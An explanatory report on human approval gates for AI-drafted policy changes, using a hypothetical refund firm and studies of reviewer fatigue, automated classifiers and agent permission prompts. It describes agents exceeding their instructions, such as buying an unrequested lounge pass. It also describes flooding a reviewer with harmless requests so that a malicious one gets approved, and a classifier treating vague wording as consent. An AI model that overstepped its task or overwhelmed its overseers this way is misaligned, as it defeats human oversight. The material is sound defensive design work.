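The draft keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% tests for changes to a rating system but shortens the list of changes that always need permission. For example, a bank that added a new risk factor to a model would usually only need to give advance notice, unless the change crossed a percentage threshold or substantially altered how the model ranks borrowers. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would still need permission, however small the numerical effect. The draft also details the ban on splitting changes. Modifications of the same nature would count as one change, although a bank could separate them under a notified plan if the work took more than a year.

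Ettl (2026), the EBA's acting chairperson, notified the Commission of the draft on March 30, 2026, in *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)*. The Commission must endorse the draft before it can become law, and the EU's official database lists the 2014 regulation as in force.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has relaxed its procedure for approving changes to banks' internal risk models. According to *ECB, bankaların iç risk modeli değişikliklerini daha hızlı onaylayacak*, a report in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, the ECB carried out 74 on-site model inspections in the year before the announcement, and 90% of them followed banks' requests for a first approval or a material change. From October 1, 2026, banks can put most material changes into use soon after applying. If a new model lowers risk weights, the ECB limits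 the capital benefit until it has finished any on-site assessment. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases.

### Testing whether a threshold makes a difference

Organizations often choose thresholds by expert judgment and then check them on a few examples. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) takes this approach to a related decision, whether a bank should automate a job. Its protocol, from the Santander AI Lab, first requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores four risks from 0 to 1: lost expertise, weaker resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. Any score of 0.70 or more rules out full automation. If all four scores are lower, the job still needs human supervision when their weighted average is 0.60 or more.

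That final average avoids the fault of other combined scores because it can only add a restriction. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each separate test but fails the one on the average. The refund firm could similarly send a person any draft that comes close to several limits without crossing any.

There is little evidence for the specific weights and thresholds. Experts at the lab agreed on them, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tested them on four stylized jobs, which they had also used to calibrate the 0.60 figure. They report that the 0.70 threshold could rise by at least 14% without changing any of the four outcomes. But none of the scores compared with it fell between 0.32 and 0.80, so any threshold in that range would have sorted the jobs the same way. Only one job got as far as the final average, where it scored 0.10, so the examples cannot show whether 0.60 is better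 than 0.30. The lab has begun studying past automation decisions but has no results yet.

Examples near the boundary would be more informative. The refund firm could collect past drafts that scored between $5,000 and $20,000 and find out which ones caused losses. It could then use half of the drafts to choose a threshold and the other half to test it fairly.

A threshold can also have no effect because another one is stricter. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, found an example using past moderation decisions from Reddit, where both work. They wanted to identify communities where an AI system could safely moderate posts without human review. A second AI model judged whether each decision was defensible (it followed from the community's written rules) and whether it was ambiguous (the same rules could have supported the opposite decision). A community qualified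 if at least 90% of its decisions were defensible and no more than 15% were ambiguous.

They tried four pairs of thresholds on 109,186 decisions from 270 communities:

| Minimum defensible | Maximum ambiguous | Communities that qualify | Indefensible decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 84.7% | 3.08% |
| 85% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| 90% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| 95% | 10% | 62.7% | 2.36% |

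Raising the defensibility requirement from 85% to 90% changed nothing, because every community that would have failed the higher standard had already failed the ambiguity test. The other steps in the table changed both thresholds at once, so they cannot show which one made the difference. O'Herlihy and Català report that their chosen pair reduces risk by 64.9%, but their rates, 5.66% before and 2.72% after, amount to a 52% reduction. The gate made no live decisions, and an AI model judged what was defensible.

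The same thing could happen at the refund firm. Suppose it keeps its old rule that any change releasing more than $50,000 a week needs human authorization, alongside the new $10,000 threshold on the impact score. A cash change reaches the score threshold at $1,000 a week, and a store-credit change reaches it at $25,000 a week. Lowering the weekly cap from $50,000 to $30,000 would therefore send the head of refunds no extra drafts of either kind, even though the policy would look stricter. Before changing a threshold, the firm should run several months of past drafts through the gate, alter one number at a time, and count which drafts move to another tier.

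### Whether repeated approvals justify a higher threshold

If the head of refunds has approved a hundred similar drafts in a row, the firm may question whether she needs to see the next one. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, argue that repeated approval of similar actions may mean a system can safely automate them, while frequent overrides may call for tighter limits. They propose monitoring results as well as decisions. They present this approach as part of a design and give no data to support it.

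Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating approvals as a sign of what people want, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or deadline pressure. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. This evidence is self-reported. It also concerns frequent requests from coding agents, so a manager who reviews 30 policy changes a week may be more attentive.

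A short calculation shows why the approvals alone cannot settle the question. Three situations could lie behind a hundred approvals in a row:

| Situation | Chance of 100 approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of them | 3% |
| 0.1% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of them | 93% |
| 5% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer approves everything | 100% |

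The figures assume that the reviewer never refuses a good draft. Her unbroken run of approvals makes it unlikely that the proposer is often wrong and she is reviewing attentively. But the run is almost equally likely if the proposer is excellent or if she has stopped reading. The threshold formula has the same ambiguity, because a fall in either *p* or *q* raises the threshold, but only a fall in *p* means that the drafts have become safer.

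Cheng and Cheng are right that a good record can justify less review, but the record has to include how the changes turned out. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong, the firm needs about 300 consecutive drafts without a fault, whether caught in review or discovered later. At 30 loosening drafts a week, that takes ten weeks, plus up to ten more for hidden faults in the last drafts to appear. If the reviewer still catches 70% of wrong drafts, an error rate of 1% would justify raising the threshold from $12,900 to about $64,000.

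The higher threshold should apply only to the kind of change the record covers. Three hundred harmless adjustments to store-credit limits are little evidence that a change to identity checks would be safe. The firm should also restart the record when it replaces the model behind its proposer, because the new model may make different mistakes. After the threshold rises, people should still inspect a random sample of the automatic changes so that the firm can tell whether the error rate has stayed low.

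### Who may change the thresholds

A threshold is one of the gate's own settings, so the gate should reject any draft that would change it. Otherwise, a tired reviewer could end her own future reviews with a single approval.

The head of refunds should not raise the threshold alone either, since a higher one would shorten her queue. The team that runs the proposer has a similar interest, because more of its drafts would take effect immediately. Both can argue for a change, but people who answer for the losses should decide, such as the finance director and an independent risk officer, with both signing.

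The estimates behind the threshold need the same protection. If someone raises the assumed cost of delay from $300 to $1,500 a day, the threshold rises from $12,900 to about $47,000, though no one appears to have changed it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues treat each change to a weight or threshold as a versioned, dated record that an approver signs. They want to stop an organization from adjusting the numbers until it gets the answer it prefers and calling this fine-tuning. The record should also include the evidence for the new figure and how many recent drafts that figure would have moved to another tier.

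Lowering a threshold can be simpler, because it sends more changes to a person. After a suspicious incident, a manager on duty should be able to lower it immediately and tell the finance director afterward. The threshold should return to the last approved level after a few days unless both signatories confirm the change, since a long queue would tire the head of refunds.

European banks cannot alter the percentages that decide when they need permission, but the EBA draft would let each bank define when a change significantly affects which loans it classifies as in default. The bank would report changes to its policy on material changes only after making them. A supervisor could still step in, but possibly only after the bank had used its new definition to classify several changes. The refund firm can avoid this by requiring both signatures before any new definition takes effect.

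## Whether the reviewer's decision is a real check

The threshold formula depends on how often the reviewer catches a wrong change, and nobody can work out that rate from a signature. The gate can verify that the head of refunds signed the $500 draft at 15:00 on Thursday, but not whether she read it for 20 minutes or two seconds. Most of the evidence on what reviewers catch comes from people who supervise AI agents one action at a time.

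### How often people catch a dangerous request

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little about whether users review the requests carefully, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

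Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed the dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI classifier that checks each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

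Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Also, the testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting real work might do better. But the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

Tiredness explains only part of the result, since even testers who had seen few requests missed about five dangerous commands in six. On these figures, a firm that kept its reviewers fresh would raise their catch rate from 5% to only 17%.

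Two smaller experiments found higher rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, using one of four screens. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions, such as by trying to buy an airport lounge pass the task did not call for.

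| Experiment | People in the group | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain approval prompt | 20 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% |

People caught far more of the bad requests in experiments where such requests were common. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table cannot prove that rarity caused the difference, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. At the refund firm, only one or two of the 30 loosening drafts in a typical week are wrong.

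### From action prompts to policy changes

A draft policy change is more like a plan than a single command, and people seem to treat plans differently. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users are clearly reading the plans, but many rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users approved.

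The head of refunds has some advantages over the testers. She sees 30 drafts a week instead of dozens of requests in a session, she knows the business, and she is accountable for the losses. But her task is harder. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, while "$500 for customers of more than a year" looks generous and sensible. The danger is in how fraudsters would use the rule, and she may not learn of a mistake for ten weeks.

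Code review is probably a closer comparison, because the reviewer judges a prepared change that will stay in force. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

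Yet developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the number of later fixes did not rise either. The quick approvals may have been correct, the automated reviewers may have caught the faults, or some faults may not have been discovered yet. The study is good evidence that reviewers with heavy workloads engage less with each change, but not that this leads to more harm.

Some changes get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed proposed changes in public AI software projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use, but fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. A fail-closed gate can hold such changes until someone signs off, but it cannot ensure that the person reviews them carefully.

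Since none of these studies measured reviewers of policy changes, a firm has to test its own reviewers. It can plant drafts with known faults among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands, and program the gate to discard them even if the reviewer signs them. Of ten planted drafts, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate should find about seven, and one with a 14% catch rate only one or two.

### How many drafts one person can review

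Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes and the head of refunds can spare 12 hours a week. The 30 loosening drafts take 10 hours, which fits. If the gate also sent her the 70 tightening drafts, reviewing all 100 would take about 33 hours. To finish in 12, she would have to cut each review to about seven minutes.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a reviewer gets too much to read. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a cutoff run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The person judges the first *C* actions perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. For the *n*th review, where *n* is greater than *C*, the chance is

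max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)).

A high cutoff lets the guard's own mistakes through, while a low one exhausts the person. Turan simulated both effects on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and looked for the cutoff that let through the fewest dangerous actions:

| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best share to send to the person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
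|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than sending a selection. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the result depends on that assumption. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which looks generous beside Anthropic's 17%. And the formula has no term for rest, which matters for someone who spreads her reviews over a week.

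Despite those limits, the curve can illustrate the refund firm's choice. Twelve hours is enough for 36 reviews, so let *C* be 36. With only the 30 loosening drafts to review, the head of refunds would catch every wrong one. If the 70 tightening drafts were mixed in, her average catch rate would fall to about 64%, weakening protection against the loosening changes, which need it most.

Turan's guard must either show an action to a tired person or let it run, whereas a fail-closed gate can also leave a draft waiting. If 50 loosening drafts arrived in one week, the head of refunds could review the 36 with the highest impact scores and leave the other 14 for later or let them expire. The excess then causes delay rather than reducing safety, provided that she stops when her hours run out. A manager who tells her to clear the queue by Friday removes that protection.

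The same rule helps against an attacker who floods the reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, a guard sent 88% of routine actions to a person with a capacity of 25. An attacker who placed 50 harmless actions ahead of a malicious one got the malicious one approved about 40% of the time. Someone could flood the refund firm's reviewer by filing hundreds of false complaints, which the proposer would turn into drafts. A weekly limit on drafts from each source of evidence would keep these drafts from filling the queue.

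### Deciding in advance

A reviewer can shorten her queue with a pre-authorized range, which lets some changes take effect without a new signature. Yan's experiment suggests that people often avoid making such decisions in advance. One group of 35 participants set standing rules for an agent before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. A second group of 34 approved every action individually, and a third group of 44 had an AI model approve some actions and refer the rest to them.

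After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions case by case. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

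Yan could not determine why this group approved so readily. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test that. The later recruits all joined the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment. Among earlier participants, though, the gap was 25.0 points. The four categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted.

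Broad categories don't explain every choice of "ask", however. Both of the day's attempts to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's confidence in the process is poor evidence that it works.

A pre-authorized range should therefore contain only definite answers. The head of refunds could write "apply any store-credit limit up to $220" and "refuse any draft that removes an identity check". An entry such as "ask me about gift cards" would leave the decision open and use up more of her 12 hours. The entries also need to be narrower than Yan's categories and should specify an amount, a type of refund and an expiry date.

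### What the reviewer should see

Many approval requests don't show the reviewer what the proposed action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command can run a long script that the user never sees.

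Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better screen helps. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so a reviewer can spot the violation only by connecting the request to the earlier step. Each of the four screens went to 20 people:

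| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The summary made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the summary. Reviewers may need to see each of those links separately.

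For the $500 draft, the gate could build this screen from its own records:

| Item | What the head of refunds sees |
|---|---|
| Rule in force | Refunds up to $200 for all customers (version 7) |
| Exact change | Refunds up to $500 for customers of more than a year |
| Newly allowed | Refunds of $201 to $500 on those accounts, about 400 a week |
| Total change since a person last reviewed this limit | An increase of $300 |
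| Result on past requests | About $8,000 a week paid on requests that staff refused as fraud |
| Highest plausible loss | $200,000 a week, or $2 million before anyone notices |
| What the firm cannot recover | Cash already paid |
| What the gate could not check | Whether fraudsters will start buying old accounts |
| If she refuses or does not answer | The $200 limit stays, and staff handle the 400 requests at about $4,000 a week |

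Each figure should link to the records behind it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, and they recommend showing missing evidence as missing. The last row matters because a reviewer who sees only the risks of a change may refuse everything. Approvals of harmless requests also fell slightly as the screens improved.

The reviewer should see the proposer's argument for the change last, or only after clicking a link. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because these could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added those explanations and the output of the agent's tools to the classifier's input, it did worse on a set of risky actions. People may respond differently, but a fluent justification could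 plausibly sway them too.

The screen should also have no "approve all" or "don't ask again" button. In Claude Code, 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. A reviewer who wants fewer requests should have to write a pre-authorized range, which other people can inspect.

### When a second reviewer adds independence

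A second signature helps less when the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each catch 70% of wrong changes would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent, but only 70% if they missed the same ones.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the testers' and the classifier's mistakes overlap. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier refused would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, up from 937 with the classifier alone. Even a person and a program tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some commands looked more innocent than others. Two managers who have the same training and read the same summary will probably share more of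 their mistakes.

The gate can keep the two decisions separate by sending the draft to both reviewers at once and hiding each answer until both have responded. The firm also has to give the reviewers different questions and different evidence, and neither should report to the other. For the $500 draft, the head of refunds could judge the effect on customers and staff, while the finance director examines fraud reports and how much money the firm could recover.

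The choice of reviewers also matters. Turan had a language model play a cautious, a compliance-minded and a pragmatic reviewer, and compared their risk labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The cautious reviewer's kappa was 0.71 with the compliance-minded reviewer and 0.42 with the pragmatic one. A firm that paired the cautious and compliance-minded reviewers would often get the same opinion twice. The reviewers were simulated, and disagreement doesn't make either one right, but it gives the firm a reason to look again.

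### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The category could cover a bank's automated lending rules but probably not a refund desk.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that organizations using these systems must give overseers enough training, authority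 and support.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve rule changes in advance. A policy gate could be one of the oversight measures, but it would not be enough alone, because refusing a change does not stop a system that is already running. The article requires two people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

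These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of technical standards, so companies should not count on another delay.

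The rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. An organization whose software keeps rewriting its policies should get legal advice on when those changes add up to a significant design change.

The law also leaves open how to prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognize their own automation bias. Testing reviewers with drafts that contain planted faults would show how often they catch a fault, whereas a log of signatures would show only that they took part.

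### Whether an automated reviewer can take the person's place

The classifier's 89% does not by itself justify letting software authorize policy changes, because Anthropic's other tests gave less favorable results. An earlier version of the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the results to cut its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

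In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but accepted something vague as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An automated reviewer at the refund firm could make the same mistake with a request for faster refunds in a memo. The gate avoids this by accepting only an authorized person's signature on the exact change.

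Software is more useful as an extra source of refusals. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. With one AI agent, it reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. When the monitor had incomplete records and blocked everything it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

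An automated reviewer may not save the head of refunds much time, though. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that software maintainers' overall workload rose after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, and that people submitted many more changes in the first month. In a survey of code reviewers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by a growing volume of AI-written code. The survey result is a correlation, and teams with the heaviest load may be more likely to adopt AI review.

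Filtering also makes the person's task harder in one respect. Suppose an automated reviewer removes 89% of the refund firm's wrong drafts before the head of refunds sees them. The wrong share of her queue falls from 5% to about 0.6%, so she sees a wrong draft roughly once every six weeks. The wrong drafts that remain are the ones the software missed. If the screen labels a draft "passed AI review", she has even less reason to read it closely.

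The firm can reduce this effect by hiding the automated verdict until the human reviewer has recorded her own, and by planting enough faulty drafts that she expects to find some. It should also build the automated reviewer on a different model from the proposer's, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults. The automated reviewer may then refuse a draft, return it for more evidence or move it up the queue, but any draft above the impact threshold still needs the human reviewer's signature.

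## What the gate costs in speed and how to recover it

While a draft waits for the head of refunds, the old rule stays in force, which costs the firm money whenever the new rule would have been better. In the photograph fraud, the wait cost $119,700 over one weekend. Some engineers conclude from cases like this that human approval is too slow for automated systems.

### The case that people are too slow

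*Governing at Machine Speed* cites a security company's report of an intruder who moved from one machine to another within 27 seconds, too fast for a person to notice an alert, assess it, escalate it and act. The paper therefore proposes the Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer (AGIL), software that would sit between a company's AI systems and its data. AGIL would permit, modify, deny or escalate each interaction, usually within 100 milliseconds.

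Nobody has built a prototype of AGIL, so the 100 milliseconds is only a target. The 27 seconds measures how fast an attacker can use access, not how fast a rule has to change. Software that enforces an existing rule can block an intruder in milliseconds while a draft of a new rule waits for days. AGIL would keep enforcement separate from rule changes in this way, since authorized people would set its policy definitions, enforcement thresholds and exception rules. The paper is less clear about the part of AGIL that learns from enforcement logs. It describes that part as recommending policy updates, which would leave the gate in place, but cites as a precedent "autonomous policy adjustment", which would remove it.

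In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, engineering leader Rahul Chandel cites business delays to argue for "autonomic governance", in which systems enforce changing policies and adjust their own approach to risk within preset limits. Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, and every new algorithm triggered weeks of legal and compliance review. Chandel reports that autonomic systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review did, but gives no failure rates for either.

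In the comments below the essay, a critic objects that governance requires a separation of powers, which is lost when a system governs itself. Chandel replies that people define the rules, software executes them, and the system must halt and escalate to a person in any high-stakes case. The two therefore disagree little about a gate on important rule changes. Two million messages a second under one rule need only one review of that rule, so the message rate is a weaker complaint than the weeks of delay. Much of that delay was probably spent waiting for a reviewer, not on the review itself.

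### How the wait grows with the number of drafts

The head of refunds can complete 36 reviews in her 12 hours a week. If *capacity* is the number of drafts she can review in a week and *arrivals* is the number that reach her, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time in weeks from a draft's arrival to her decision:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random, that some reviews take much longer than others, and that one reviewer takes drafts in order and spreads her work evenly over the week. With 30 drafts a week, the average delay is 1/6 of a week, or 28 hours, even though a typical review takes only 20 minutes.

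| Drafts a week | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided drafts | Drafts that take more than seven days | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 hours | 1 | Almost none | $7,600 |
| 30 | 28 hours | 5 | 0.2% | $14,300 |
| 33 | 56 hours | 11 | 5% | $24,300 |
| 35 | 7 days | 35 | 37% | $64,000 |

The last column uses the earlier threshold formula, assuming that a review costs $150, each day of delay costs $300, and the reviewer catches 70% of wrong drafts. As the queue lengthens, reviewing a moderately risky draft can cost more than the loss it prevents.

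Going from 18 drafts to 30 adds 19 hours to the average, and the next five drafts add almost six days. A reviewer close to her limit has little spare time to clear the backlog from a busy day, and she cannot work ahead on a quiet day because the next drafts have not arrived. At 36 drafts or more, the backlog keeps growing until drafts start to expire. The firm's seven-day deadline would limit the queue, but only by refusing good drafts that nobody had read.

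A little spare reviewing capacity can greatly shorten the wait. If the head of refunds found two more hours a week, she could complete 42 reviews, and the average time for 35 drafts would fall from a week to a day. If the proposer submitted all 30 drafts together on Monday morning, the average decision would take about 72 hours, even though the weekly workload was the same. Reading the drafts with the highest cost of delay first would not shorten the average wait, but it would reduce the total cost of delay.

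### What approval has cost software teams

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey report on software delivery, found that respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported one explanation for why formal approval might do harm, which is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches carry more risk.

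These are correlations from a survey. DORA's measure of performance includes speed, so slow approval lowers a team's score almost by definition. DORA also notes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, which means failures may have caused some of the approvals.

The report favors approval by another member of the same team, combined with automatic limits that apply even after approval, such as a cap on added computing costs. The head of refunds is more like a teammate than a distant board, because she runs the operation that the rules govern. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against sending her drafts to a monthly committee than against having her approve them. It also found that respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so the firm should publish its tiers and usual response times.

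The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) draws on firms' own records of more than a million changes made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Even so, 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are more complex, so that gap does not prove the boards were useless, but their approval record gives little sign that they filtered out bad changes. Firms that released smaller changes more often had better results, as did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. This suggests that frequent change and settled controls can coexist.

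Consistent with earlier DORA work on speed, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, but it warns that faster review is unlikely to help a team whose delays lie elsewhere. AI has since shifted more of the work to checking. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* draws on 1,110 comments from Google engineers, who often used the time they saved writing code to verify it. It also cites a 2025 DORA survey in which greater AI use was associated with more output and less stable delivery.

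Human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied as code output outgrew the number of reviewers. By April 2026, the volume of proposed code changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Review slowed by roughly 12% for the average developer who adopted AI, even though automated review expanded from about 19% of changes to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar decline in human review in public AI projects. People reviewed about half of the most automated contributors' changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and less than 30% later.

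Extra drafts cause delay at a fail-closed gate. If the proposer doubled its loosening drafts to 60 a week, the head of refunds' backlog would grow by 24 drafts a week. The firm could limit the proposer to the 30 drafts with the highest expected benefit. But a proposer with a quota may combine unrelated edits in each draft, recreating the large batches that DORA warns about, so the limit should count edited rules instead of drafts.

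### What haste cost Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks. On December 5, 2025, its engineers were working urgently to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory for inspection, and the engineers began raising the limit on that memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). They released this change gradually.

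During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. The tool did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off, using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software. The software correctly skipped the disabled rule, but then looked for a result that the rule had never produced. Requests to the affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, returned errors. Automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident within three minutes, but the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

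The change would probably have received a low impact score because it appeared to affect no customers. The engineers also followed an established procedure, so a second person would have had little reason to object. Releasing the setting to a few servers first would probably have exposed the bug with much less damage. The outage is therefore better evidence for gradual release, even of changes that look harmless, than for requiring more approvals.

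Cloudflare drew the same lesson in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan it published two weeks later. The plan also covers a November 18 outage that began with an automatic update to a bot-detection system. In both outages, a faulty setting reached the whole network in seconds, a speed the plan describes as useful but "rarely necessary". By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in steps, monitoring each step and reversing it automatically if errors appeared. Changes were still frequent, with one service starting more than 50 deployments in a week and releasing each change to free customers first.

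### Staged rollout of a policy change

The refund firm could first apply the $500 limit to 5% of eligible accounts. That would cover about 20 requests a week and expose $10,000 instead of $200,000. A software fault or a mistyped amount would show up within hours.

The firm expects to need ten weeks to notice abuse of cash refunds, so a one-day trial without errors is almost no evidence about fraud, the main risk. A ten-week trial would cap the possible loss at $100,000, but most honest customers would wait ten weeks for the higher limit. The trial could also make the change look safer than it is, because fraudsters may not bother to buy old accounts when only one in 20 has the higher limit.

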